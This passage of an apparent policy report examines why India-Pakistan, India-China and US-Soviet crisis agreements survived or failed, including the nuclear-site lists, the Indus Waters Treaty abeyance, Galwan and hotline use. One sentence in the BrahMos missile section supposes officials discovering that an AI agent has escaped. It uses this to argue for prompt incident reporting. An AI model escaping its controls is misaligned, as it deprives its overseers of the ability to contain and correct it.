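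The rule that ships must stay three nautical miles apart did not prevent the collision and could not help the two governments establish who was at fault. Ahmad Saeed, a retired Pakistani vice admiral quoted in *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation* (Hussain, 2026), said that the agreement sets a distance but has no rules for manoeuvring and no procedure for investigating incidents. The Indian and Pakistani governments made their accusations in public within a day, whereas American and Soviet admirals could raise a collision at their private yearly review.

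Public records give the following picture of the five agreements:

| Agreement | Record in crises | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attack, 1988 | Lists always on time; no confirmed deliberate attack | In force |
| Exercises and warships, 1991 | Few notices made public; warships collided in 2011 and 2026 | Both governments cited it in September 2026 |
| Airspace, 1991 | Broken in February 2019 and May 2025 | Neither side has formally ended it |
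| Missile-test notice, 2005 | Usually carried out; public warning issued in April 2025 | Neither side has formally ended it |
| Nuclear weapon accidents, 2007 | No known accident to report | Extended in 2012 and 2017; Stimson Center still counted it in 2024 |

### Why some promises lasted

The non-attack agreement requires India and Pakistan to send each other lists of their nuclear facilities on a set schedule and not to attack the facilities listed. The two commitments have probably lasted for different reasons, and each can usefully be compared with another agreement between the two countries.

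Twice a year, India and Pakistan also exchange lists of the prisoners they hold from each other's country. Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India swap key lists after pulling back from brink*, reports that Pakistan handed over the names of 257 Indian prisoners, 199 of them fishermen, on the same day in January 2026 that the two countries exchanged their nuclear lists. They had also exchanged prisoner lists on 1 July 2025, seven weeks after the ceasefire. Fear of a shared disaster cannot explain why the prisoner exchanges continue, because an error in a prisoner list would not cause radioactive contamination. But each exchange has a fixed date and requires only a short meeting in each capital between a foreign ministry official and the other country's diplomat. Routine and the little effort involved would be enough to explain why both the prisoner and nuclear exchanges continue.

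Routine does less to explain why neither side has knowingly bombed a listed nuclear site. The 1991 ban on approaching the other country's airspace is also short, applies equally to both sides and is easy to follow in peacetime. Yet India broke it when it bombed Balakot, and both countries disregarded it in May 2025. Once a government had decided to attack, it had reason to fly across the border but not to bomb a reactor. Simple text and equal duties did not prevent the airspace violations, so they probably don't explain why the nuclear agreement has held.

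Besides fallout, an attacker had to fear retaliation against its own nuclear plants, foreign condemnation and, after 1998, nuclear war. This mutual vulnerability explains the restraint well, but it would also have restrained India and Pakistan without an agreement, so sceptics can still argue that the agreement added nothing.

Mehmood has one argument that could answer them. He says that both countries kept air defences around their nuclear sites on high alert before 1988 and have since relaxed and spent less on them. If they did so because of the agreement, they were relying on it, which would be evidence that it had an effect. But he infers that connection and gives no figures for the years after 1988. The danger of an Indian raid may have faded for other reasons, including Pakistan's growing ability to retaliate.

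Proposals to expand the agreement show how much its survival depends on restricting both countries only modestly and equally. In 1994 and again in 1998, India suggested adding cities and economic centres to the list of protected places. Pakistan refused both times. Its main cities lie close to the border and its conventional forces are much weaker than India's, so it relies on being able to threaten Indian cities with nuclear weapons. In 1994 it offered to consider the idea if India moved troops, long-range artillery and bombers away from the border, but India was not interested. Both governments could accept a ban on attacking nuclear plants because neither had to change its military plans very much, but they could not agree on a promise that would have restricted one side far more than the other.

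Outside rewards mattered at the start but do not explain why the agreement lasted. The Reagan administration encouraged the agreement, and Mehmood thinks signing it helped both countries avoid American sanctions in 1989. The United States imposed sanctions on both after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but they still exchanged lists the following January.

Mehmood also credits the non-attack agreement with making later ones easier, and the two countries did sign several between 1991 and 2007. But most of the nuclear measures came from two periods of better relations, early 1999 and 2004 to 2007. The countries have agreed on no new nuclear measure since 2007, and they last held formal talks on the subject in December 2012. They exchanged the lists every January throughout. If these exchanges built trust, it was not enough to produce another agreement in nineteen years, even after the BrahMos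 accident revealed a gap that both governments could have closed with little effort.

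## Two South Asian collapses: the Indus Waters Treaty and the India–China border rules

On 23 April 2025, two weeks before it fired missiles at Pakistan, India stopped carrying out the Indus Waters Treaty, which had survived three wars. The following January the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear sites as usual, so another agreement between them survived the same crisis. India's border rules with China broke down differently. In June 2020 soldiers from both countries beat one another to death but still obeyed the rules' ban on gunfire.

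### Six rivers and a joint commission

The partition of 1947 left Pakistan dependent on canals whose water came through India. In April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab shut off some of those canals for several weeks, and Pakistan has feared a repeat ever since. The World Bank brokered the Indus Waters Treaty, which the two countries signed in Karachi in September 1960 after nine years of work.

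The treaty assigns each river to one country. *The Indus Waters Treaty* (1960) gives India "unrestricted use" of the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej in the east. Pakistan has the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab in the west, which gave it roughly 80% of the water, according to *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). India also agreed to pay £62.06 million towards new canals in Pakistan. The agreement that set up the canal fund, published by the United Nations, records that the promise of aid influenced Pakistan's decision to sign.

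The western rivers flow through Indian-held territory first, so most of the detailed rules limit what India may do there. It may irrigate some land and build hydroelectric plants that run on the rivers' natural flow, with only a small pond behind each dam. With large reservoirs, India could hold back water in the planting season or release it during a flood.

Every month, each side must send the other its daily readings of river flows, reservoir releases and canal withdrawals. Each must also warn the other of floods and unusual releases as early as it can. India must supply the design of any new hydroelectric plant on the western rivers six months before starting work on the river. Each country appoints a commissioner, and the two meet at least once a year as the Permanent Indus Commission. If the commissioners cannot settle a question, a neutral expert, who is an engineer, can decide certain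 technical points, and a court of arbitration of lawyers and engineers can decide anything else.

### How it lasted through three wars

Neither India nor Pakistan renounced the Indus Waters Treaty during the wars of 1965 and 1971 or the Kargil fighting of 1999. India kept paying its yearly instalments to the canal fund after the 1965 war. Geo News' *You can't pause the IWT* (2026), a Pakistani opinion piece, says that goodwill does not explain this record. More likely, India had little to gain by leaving. With few dams on the western rivers, it could not have withheld much water, and in the 1960s it also needed the World Bank's money for development.

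The treaty became more burdensome as India built more dams. Pakistan objected to the design of two hydroelectric projects, Kishenganga and Ratle, and asked for a court of arbitration in 2016. India asked for a neutral expert to consider largely the same questions. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides the court's secretariat, the World Bank paused both appointments from December 2016 until 2022. India then refused to take part in the court's proceedings, arguing that the treaty did not allow both processes at once.

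Some of the routine work had also fallen behind schedule or stopped before India announced the abeyance in 2025. After gunmen killed Indian soldiers at Uri in September 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that blood and water could not flow together, and India put off a meeting of the commission. In 2019 India let a separate yearly arrangement for flood-season data lapse, though it said it would still report exceptional releases. The commissioners last met in May 2022.

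### Why India stopped in April 2025

India gave two explanations for putting the treaty in abeyance within two days of the Pahalgam attack, and they call for different remedies. On 23 April, it said publicly that the treaty would be in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up supporting cross-border terrorism. In a letter to Pakistan the next day, India also mentioned terrorism but began with its earlier requests to renegotiate the treaty, citing population change and the need for clean energy. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces the letter, along with Pakistan's reply that "abeyance" is not a term of international law.

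India had sent formal requests to renegotiate in January 2023 and August 2024, so it wanted changes well before the attack. In *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (Krishnan, 2026), Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, calls holding the treaty in abeyance a new lever for changing Pakistan's behaviour on terrorism. He also expects that the treaty "will not be revived in its present form." If he is right, Pakistan could meet India's public condition and still not get the old treaty back.

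Domestic politics help explain the timing. Indian voters expected an immediate response to the attack, but air strikes took two weeks to prepare. Placing the treaty in abeyance took one cabinet meeting and put no soldiers at risk. The Week's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, lists signalling to domestic audiences among the motives, alongside leverage, fuller use of the western rivers and pressure to negotiate.

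India has limited immediate power over the water. Pakistan told the court that the Chenab had risen and fallen abnormally in early May 2025 and again from the end of the month. It blamed India for emptying and refilling the reservoir at the Baglihar dam, whose permitted working storage is 37.5 million cubic metres. A flow of 800 cubic metres a second would fill that space in about 13 hours. Operators can therefore disrupt irrigation for a day or so, or longer if they also draw on deeper water, but they cannot keep the river from Pakistan for a season. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian specialist quoted by Krishnan, says large storage and diversion works would take years or decades to build.

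### What the law allows

The Indus Waters Treaty has no clause that lets one party leave or suspend it. Under Article XII(4), it continues until both governments ratify another treaty to end it. General international law has a few exceptions, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may suspend a treaty if the other side has committed a material breach, meaning that it has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose. A state may also suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Neither India nor Pakistan has ratified the convention, but these rules largely apply to them as customary law.

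Under the separate law of countermeasures, a state that has suffered a wrong may temporarily suspend an obligation it owes the wrongdoer, to press the wrongdoer to comply. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. This may have been India's best argument, because the wrong need not be a breach of the same treaty. India did not invoke it, or any article of the Vienna Convention.

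In June 2025 the Court of Arbitration decided only that India's placing the water treaty in abeyance could not end the case before it. It left open whether India had good grounds for the suspension. The court relied partly on a 1972 International Court of Justice judgment in an earlier dispute between India and Pakistan. India had barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace in 1971 and argued that the aviation treaties between the two countries were no longer operating. The International Court held that a state could not escape a treaty's dispute procedures merely by declaring the treaty suspended, because then no tribunal could check whether the suspension was lawful.

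The court answered that question on 31 August 2026, unanimously and against India. India did not take part, so the judges pieced together its case from official letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) describes how they dealt with each argument:

| Possible ground for abeyance | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| India's sovereignty | Sovereign states are still bound by the treaties they make |
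| Pakistan refused to renegotiate | The treaty contains no duty to renegotiate, and letters showed that Pakistan was willing to talk |
| Pakistan obstructed Indian dams | The treaty gives Pakistan the right to object and seek a ruling |
| Pakistan sponsored terrorism | Even if true, this would not breach a treaty about water, and India had kept building dams |
| Population, energy, climate and other changes | Foreseeable, not central to consent, or not radical in their effect |
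| Armed conflict | None existed at the time, and a treaty of this type would continue during one |
| Countermeasure | The conditions were not met, partly because abeyance disabled the treaty's means of settling disputes |

The court's answer on terrorism matters most for other agreements between rivals. India argues that a promise made in a spirit of friendship lapses when the friendship ends. The court treated the water rules as a separate bargain that wrongs committed elsewhere do not cancel. This makes insulation from other disputes a legal rule, which the court had to state because India had not kept the treaty separate in practice.

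The judges also ordered India not to pour concrete above specified levels on the dam wall and power intake at Ratle until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. He expects to give that decision around July 2027. India must also report changes to its building schedule. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the court refused two of Pakistan's requests, including one for an interim order that India return to full compliance. Refusing the interim order made little difference, because the court ruled the same day that all of India's obligations still applied.

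India rejected the ruling, calling the court "illegally constituted". The treaty's annex makes awards "final and binding" and has the court decide whether it has jurisdiction, though some Indian coverage says an award binds only if both sides accept the tribunal. The court cannot enforce its orders, but Pakistan has gained a stronger diplomatic case and a formal record that the treaty is in force, which may be useful if the two governments ever want to resume it.

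### Missing data and flood warnings

India replied to the 2025 award that it was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" while the treaty was in abeyance, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension*. Its conduct has mostly matched that statement. *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) reported in September 2026 that India was not sharing the water data the treaty requires. In May 2025, Pakistan's commissioner asked India about the strange flows on the Chenab, and two weeks later he had received no answer. According to Yousaf, Pakistan also complained that India had approved another stage of the Dulhasti hydroelectric project without informing it first.

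India still sent some flood warnings. In late August 2025, during heavy monsoon rain, its high commission in Islamabad told Pakistan that the Tawi river was likely to flood, and it sent further alerts as other rivers rose. India called the warnings humanitarian. Pakistan confirmed receiving them but objected that they should have come through the Indus commission.

The warnings show that India could stop carrying out the treaty and still find it worthwhile to send some of the same information. A warning sent as a favour can be just as useful to a village downstream if it arrives in time, but Pakistan cannot count on receiving it, and without regular readings its engineers have less to check it against. The commissioners' offices had specialists who knew the rivers, whereas an embassy can only pass on what its capital sends.

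By late 2026 neither government had changed its position. India's spokesman said in June that "we have suspended" the treaty (IANS, *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism*, 2026). A year earlier the court had noted that India's statements avoided that word. India was pursuing a tunnel to link the Chenab with the Beas and planned to flush silt from the Salal reservoir. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) judged that abeyance had given India more room for such projects but that large-scale storage or diversion was still years away. In October Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) described India's terms as unchanged.

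### Rules for a border without an agreed line

India and China have no treaty that fixes their border. The Line of Actual Control separates them, but they disagree about where it runs in several places. Each army patrols up to the line it claims, so patrols meet on ground that both consider their own.

In September 1993 the two governments agreed to respect the line without settling who owned the territory. They promised not to use or threaten force, to keep troops near the line to a minimum and to withdraw soldiers who crossed it once the other side cautioned them. In November 1996 they also agreed to avoid exercises near the line with more than about 15,000 troops and to give notice of those with more than about 5,000. They would limit tanks, heavy guns and missiles in the border areas, and keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from the line.

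Article VI of the 1996 agreement bans opening fire, setting off explosives and hunting with guns within two kilometres of the line, except on small-arms ranges. It does not ban carrying guns. Patrols often went armed, but soldiers customarily kept their rifles slung during confrontations and pushed and shouted instead.

The drafters acknowledged a weakness in Article X, which says that some of the agreement's provisions depend on a common understanding of where the line runs and commits the two sides to exchange maps. They exchanged maps of the short middle sector in 2000, but talks on the western sector, which includes Galwan, stalled two years later.

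After Chinese troops killed four Indians in an ambush in October 1975, no soldier died in fighting between the two armies until June 2020. The first 18 of those years came before the 1993 agreement, so the agreements can't explain all of this record, though their supporters often cite it. Neither government wanted another war even in the 1980s. The agreements more plausibly helped during standoffs in 2013, 2014 and 2017, when large numbers of soldiers faced one another for weeks and nobody fired.

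### Killing without gunfire at Galwan

In the spring of 2020 China moved large forces up to the western end of the line, in Ladakh. India said this violated the 1993 and 1996 agreements. China said Indian troops had crossed the line and built on the Chinese side. Commanders agreed on 6 June to pull back. On the evening of 15 June an Indian colonel led soldiers to a Chinese position in the Galwan Valley that India believed China should already have removed. The two sides fought for hours in the dark with stones, iron rods and clubs studded with nails, and some men fell into the freezing river. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own.

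Indian opposition leaders asked why the government had sent soldiers into danger unarmed. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that the soldiers had carried weapons but had not fired because of long-standing practice under the 1996 agreement and another from 2005. He was defending his government, and soldiers in a crowded night fight had other reasons not to shoot, including the risk of hitting their own side. His account is still unusually direct evidence that armed soldiers kept a commitment to restraint while their comrades were being killed.

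The soldiers had adapted to the ban by bringing clubs. The ban probably kept the death toll lower than it would have been in a firefight backed by artillery, but it could not prevent the fight because it restricted weapons without resolving the territorial dispute.

India then allowed its commanders to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. At the end of August its troops occupied heights south of Pangong Lake, and on 7 September soldiers fired shots there, the first on that border in 45 years. Each side blamed the other. Nobody was reported hit, but the ban had failed within three months of Galwan. Each side also brought in tens of thousands of extra troops, and tanks faced each other at close range, so the promise to keep forces to a minimum had failed too.

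Neither government renounced the agreements, and their foreign ministers promised in Moscow on 10 September to abide by all of them. Some of the old restraint returned. When soldiers clashed again in December 2022, at Yangtse in the eastern sector, they fought hand to hand and nobody fired.

Rebuilding took much longer than the breakdown. Troops pulled back from several points between 2020 and 2022 and left buffer zones that neither side patrolled. In October 2024 the governments agreed on patrols at the last two contested places, Depsang and Demchok, and Modi and Xi met two days later. In August 2025 the governments agreed to set up an expert group on marking parts of the border and to create new channels for generals in the eastern and middle sectors. Direct flights resumed that October. At the end of 2025 most of the extra troops were still near the line, and the two sides had no agreed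 map of it. They had restored contact and some patrols, but had not reduced their forces to the minimum level promised in 1993.

### Why the nuclear lists continued

The exchange of nuclear lists differs from the water treaty in almost every way that might matter. The ban on gunfire shares some features with each.

| | Nuclear lists | Indus Waters Treaty | India–China ban on gunfire |
|---|---|---|---|
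| Dependence | Each side has sites the other could hit | Pakistan needs water that reaches India first | Each side's patrols are exposed |
| Public visibility | Brief yearly notice; contents secret | Familiar to farmers and voters | Little known before Galwan |
| Value as leverage | Low | High for India | Low |
| Outside guarantor | None | World Bank and arbitrators | None |
| Cost of keeping it | Very low | Rose as India planned more dams | Low until patrols contest ground |
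| Outcome | Never missed | India stopped in April 2025 | Held at Galwan, broken that September |

If India withheld its nuclear list, Pakistan could withhold its own the same day, and each would lose about as much. But if India held back river water, Pakistan would have no river to hold back in return. This asymmetry fits the outcome well, and India has also been in Pakistan's position. During the 2017 standoff at Doklam, China did not send India flood-season data on the Brahmaputra, which flows from Tibet into India. China blamed work on its measuring stations, though Bangladesh said it was still receiving the data. The ban on gunfire between India and China was symmetric, but it still failed once both armies wanted the same hills.

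Public attention made the water treaty an attractive target, because Indian voters understood at once what their government was doing to Pakistan. But both foreign ministries announce the exchange of nuclear facility lists every year, so cancelling it would also have made headlines. It would have taken almost no administrative work. Neither government cancelled it, which suggests that they thought doing so was dangerous or would gain them nothing.

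The leverage argument explains why India chose this treaty but not why it waited so long. India was already upstream during the wars of 1965 and 1999 and after the Mumbai attack of 2008. By 2025 it also had more dams, a standing demand for a new treaty and a government that had been linking water to terrorism since 2016.

Outside guarantors did less than one might expect. Only the Indus Waters Treaty had them, and India stopped carrying it out. The World Bank had the most influence when it was raising money for canals and dams. Its remaining role, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration calls "essentially ministerial", is mainly to appoint people to settle disputes. Jamaat Ali Shah, a former Pakistani Indus commissioner whom Bhutta interviewed, thought lenders could press India if it sought loans for the new dams, but conceded that India was paying for them itself. Once a guarantor has nothing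 left to withhold, it cannot make a government carry out a treaty, though it can still confirm that the treaty is in force.

India wanted to escape the treaty's limits on its dams because they were burdensome. Sending river readings took little effort, but India stopped sending them too because they were part of the treaty, which it wanted to stop as a whole. Russia likewise stopped its New START notices when it suspended its participation in that treaty, although it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The nuclear and prisoner lists each belong to a separate agreement that contains nothing else either government wants to escape.

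Other India–Pakistan measures suggest a similar division. Dawn's *Indo-Pak CBMs* (2024), a column by a former Pakistani foreign secretary, appeared nine months before the Pahalgam attack and listed which measures still worked. The two countries were still notifying each other of missile tests and military exercises, but the bus from Delhi to Lahore, two rail links and trade across the Line of Control had stopped. Buses and trade are more visible than notices and give a government more to withdraw. They also cost more to run and don't protect either side from a mistaken attack.

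The table covers three agreements, too few to separate the effects of these five overlapping features. Each feature is either present or absent, so five can combine in 32 ways. The nuclear lists and the water treaty differ on all five, so any one or several of them could explain the different outcomes. A clean test would need two agreements between the same rivals that differed in only one respect during the same crisis, and nobody has designed agreements that way.

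Comparing the water treaty in 1999 and 2025 comes closer. Its text, its guarantor and the direction of the rivers were the same in both years, so none of these alone can explain why it survived Kargil but not Pahalgam. However, several other things changed between those years: India's dams, its wish to renegotiate, its domestic politics and its willingness to strike inside Pakistan.

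## Whether crisis hotlines are used when they are needed

Hotlines are among the easiest agreements for rivals to keep. The only regular duty is to test the equipment, so most hotlines stay in force and work on ordinary days. It is harder to know whether one side will send a message in an emergency and the other will answer. Indian and Pakistani generals used their hotline to stop four days of fighting in May 2025, but India apparently did not use it to warn Pakistan after accidentally firing a missile into the country in 2022.

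### A text link between two capitals

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining under the threat of war, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958. The two governments discussed the idea for years but agreed on it only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During that crisis, the leaders wrote to each other through their embassies. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave his telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and embassy staff could only hope he would not stop on the way. At one point, President Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and had to guess what the Soviet government wanted. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, writes that the United States proposed a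 link again in December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, sooner than American officials had expected.

The link carried text over a cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The American terminal was a set of teleprinters in the Pentagon. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two governments chose text over a telephone so that leaders would have time to read carefully before replying and would not have to rely on rapid translation. Operators have tested the link every day since August 1963.

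The hotline agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), requires each government only to keep the link working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its own leader. The leader does not have to answer them.

### Twenty messages in six days

The American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967. Tension between Israel and its Arab neighbours had been rising since mid-May, and Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel considered an act of war. Neither leader used the hotline in those weeks, when a message might have helped prevent the fighting.

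Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June. At 7:59 that morning, Washington time, a message arrived from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asking President Lyndon Johnson to restrain Israel. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's published records, counts 20 hotline messages between then and 10 June.

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, examined the exchange message by message. They suspect that Soviet leaders drafted the first message before the war began. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were also fighting by the time it was sent, and everything in it could have waited a few hours for the embassy. Kosygin had also inspected the machine beforehand and said the line might be needed soon. The message may therefore have been an attempt to buy time for the Arab armies, but Simon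 and Simon concede that nobody can settle what Moscow intended without better Soviet records.

The second day showed that a fast hotline helps little when governments are slow to act. The Soviet leadership apparently decided on its next message during the night of 5 June but did not send it for about ten hours. Johnson replied five hours later. By then, American and Soviet diplomats were already negotiating at the United Nations in New York.

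Johnson used his reply to complain about Soviet press claims that American aircraft were fighting alongside Israel. American diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect. This time Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether they had seen American planes taking part. They had not, and the Soviet media dropped the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American officials kept protesting.

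On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. American carrier aircraft went to investigate, and Soviet observers could easily have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline what the aircraft were doing. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had. This was close to the hotline's intended use, which was to let one government explain a sudden military movement before the other could misread it.

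Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take any necessary action, "including military". Johnson made no threats over the hotline, but he ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Johnson assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, and Kosygin agreed to contact Damascus, where the United States no longer had an embassy. The fighting ended that day.

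It is hard to say whether the hotline made that last morning safer, because it sped up both Kosygin's threat and Johnson's answer. Simon and Simon point out that a Soviet intelligence officer had arranged to meet an American official for lunch that day to find out how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union intervened. The leaders had finished their exchange before his report could influence it.

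American presidents have also used the hotline to apply pressure. In a memoir Miller cites, Henry Kissinger says he helped draft a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline to send his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A count of how often leaders used the hotline would therefore include threats as well as reassurances.

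### The ambassador's route in October 1973

The hotline worked quickly at first during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. On 23 October Leonid Brezhnev complained that Israel had broken the ceasefire. His message, published as *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), was marked as a hotline message and reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. Richard Nixon answered 34 minutes later.

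Brezhnev's warning the next day that the Soviet Union might act alone was far more dangerous, but it seems not to have come over the hotline. The published copy, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), is not marked as a hotline message and comes from the file of papers that Dobrynin and Kissinger exchanged. The warning arrived at 10 p.m. Nixon's reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 the next morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. In those seven hours and 40 minutes, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. The equipment did not cause the delay. Nixon later wrote that "words were not making our point" and that the situation called for action.

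Brezhnev's calmer answer on 25 October also went through the ambassador. He no longer proposed sending troops and agreed that Soviet and American observers should work together. Dobrynin's record, *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1973), says Kissinger was clearly satisfied and had hoped for such a reply but had not been sure of it. The leaders then returned to the hotline. On 27 October, in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon discussed food and blood supplies for the encircled Egyptian army and explained the alert by quoting Brezhnev's threat.

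By 1973 Dobrynin and Kissinger spoke often, and each could reach his leader within minutes. The hotline was no longer much faster, so the two governments treated it as one channel among several. American and Russian leaders later preferred telephone calls, according to The Moscow Times' *50 Years Later, U.S.-Moscow Hotline Still Relevant*.

### Two lines between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have two main hotlines. One connects their armies' directors general of military operations. The other, which the two governments agreed to set up in 2004, connects their foreign secretaries, the most senior officials in their foreign ministries.

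The Indian and Pakistani armies speak on the military line every Tuesday at 10 a.m., mostly about events along the Line of Control. Open's *The All-Weather Hotline* says these weekly calls have continued through every rise in tension. A major or lieutenant colonel is always on duty at the Indian end of the line, which connects to the Pakistani army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, according to Rahul Singh of the Hindustan Times. The line also helped the armies renew their ceasefire on the Line of Control in 2021.

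The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations were still talking on 29 April 2025, a week after the Pahalgam attack. When India fired its first missiles on 7 May, its director general, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain to his counterpart that the targets were militant sites. By Ghai's account, Pakistan brusquely turned him away and told him to expect a severe response. The officers knew the procedure and the line worked, but Pakistan intended to strike back before it discussed ending the fighting.

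Three days later Pakistan made the call. Its message reached Ghai as he was preparing for the next round of fighting, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). He and Major General Kashif Abdullah spoke at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May and agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Drones and shooting continued that evening. India complained in another hotline message, and the ceasefire then took hold. The generals spoke again on 12 May for about 45 minutes and agreed to keep up their weekly contact, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan, India DGMOs establish first hotline contact* (2025).

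Indian and Pakistani generals arranged the ceasefire over the hotline, but the decision to stop may not have been made there. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government confirmed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. His claim to the credit and India's could both be partly true, since American officials may have persuaded leaders to stop while the generals arranged when and how. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024) cites an account that the hotline also helped coordinate the Pakistani army's withdrawal from Indian territory in 1999, after leaders had made the political decision. Without a trusted line, two armies that both want to stop may keep shooting for hours because neither knows when the other will stop.

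The Stimson Center knows of no crisis in which either country used the foreign secretaries' line. The line has no weekly call, and the officials at each end do not command troops. Egilsson (2006), in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, argues that governments increasingly value hotlines more for their prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis. The foreign secretaries' line fits that description better than the generals' line.

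### The missile that landed at Mian Channu

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile with no live warhead. The times below are in Pakistan Standard Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43 p.m. | Pakistan's air defence centre detects a fast object inside India |
| About 6:46 p.m. | The missile turns and crosses into Pakistan |
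| About 6:50 p.m. | It comes down near Mian Channu, in Punjab province, and damages property |
| 10 March, evening | Pakistan's military announces the intrusion |
| 11 March | India says that it fired the missile by accident |

The Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad's *India's Accidental Missile Launch* reports that the missile flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds and spent the last 3 minutes and 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace. It therefore crossed the border about three minutes into its flight. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* gives 6:43 p.m. as the time it entered Pakistan, but the Pakistani military spokesman said that radar had picked it up at that time while it was still over India.

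When an Indian missile went astray, India had a hotline that could reach Rawalpindi in seconds. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that India did not use it, and that air force officers instead shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches. It also reports that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong.

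In The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile*, one retired Indian officer disputes this account, saying that India quickly warned Pakistan over the military hotline, but The Wire could not confirm his claim. Pakistani officials deny receiving any message. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, makes the stronger point that no official Indian statement mentioned a warning. India would have had every reason to announce a warning, so it probably did not send one.

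A warning could hardly have arrived before the missile. In under seven minutes, the crew would have had to realise what had happened and report it, and a general would have had to approve the call. A warning would have mattered more in the following hour, when Pakistani commanders had to decide whether this was an accident, a test of their defences or the first missile of several. Their only evidence was the missile itself. A single unarmed missile on a quiet evening was reassuring, but it would have been much less so in May 2025.

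No participant has publicly explained why India did not call. The air force had launched the missile but the army ran the hotline, so news of the accident had to pass from one service to the other. A call would also have meant admitting a humiliating failure. India did use the line in October 2011, when bad weather took one of its army helicopters into Pakistani-held territory, and Pakistan returned the aircraft and crew the same day. Only Pakistan could return them, whereas India had nothing to ask Pakistan for after the BrahMos launch.

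India also may not have known at first what had gone wrong. Its statement of 11 March blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Five months later, after an inquiry, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in. In a prompt call, India would therefore have had to say that it had lost control of a missile and could not yet explain why. Officials who discover that an AI agent has escaped would probably face the same problem, because they would know what it was doing well before they knew the cause. An agreement that lets them wait for a full explanation before calling would allow a delay like India's.

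### Calls that China did not take

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, dates from January 1998. Unlike the American–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it set no rules for how crews should behave when they meet. The two countries also opened a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008.

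The maritime agreement was three years old when an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but nobody in Beijing would take his calls for hours. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days and demanded an apology. It released them after Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. China presented this as an apology, but the United States said it was not one. The maritime consultation forum held a special meeting on the collision in September, more than five months later.

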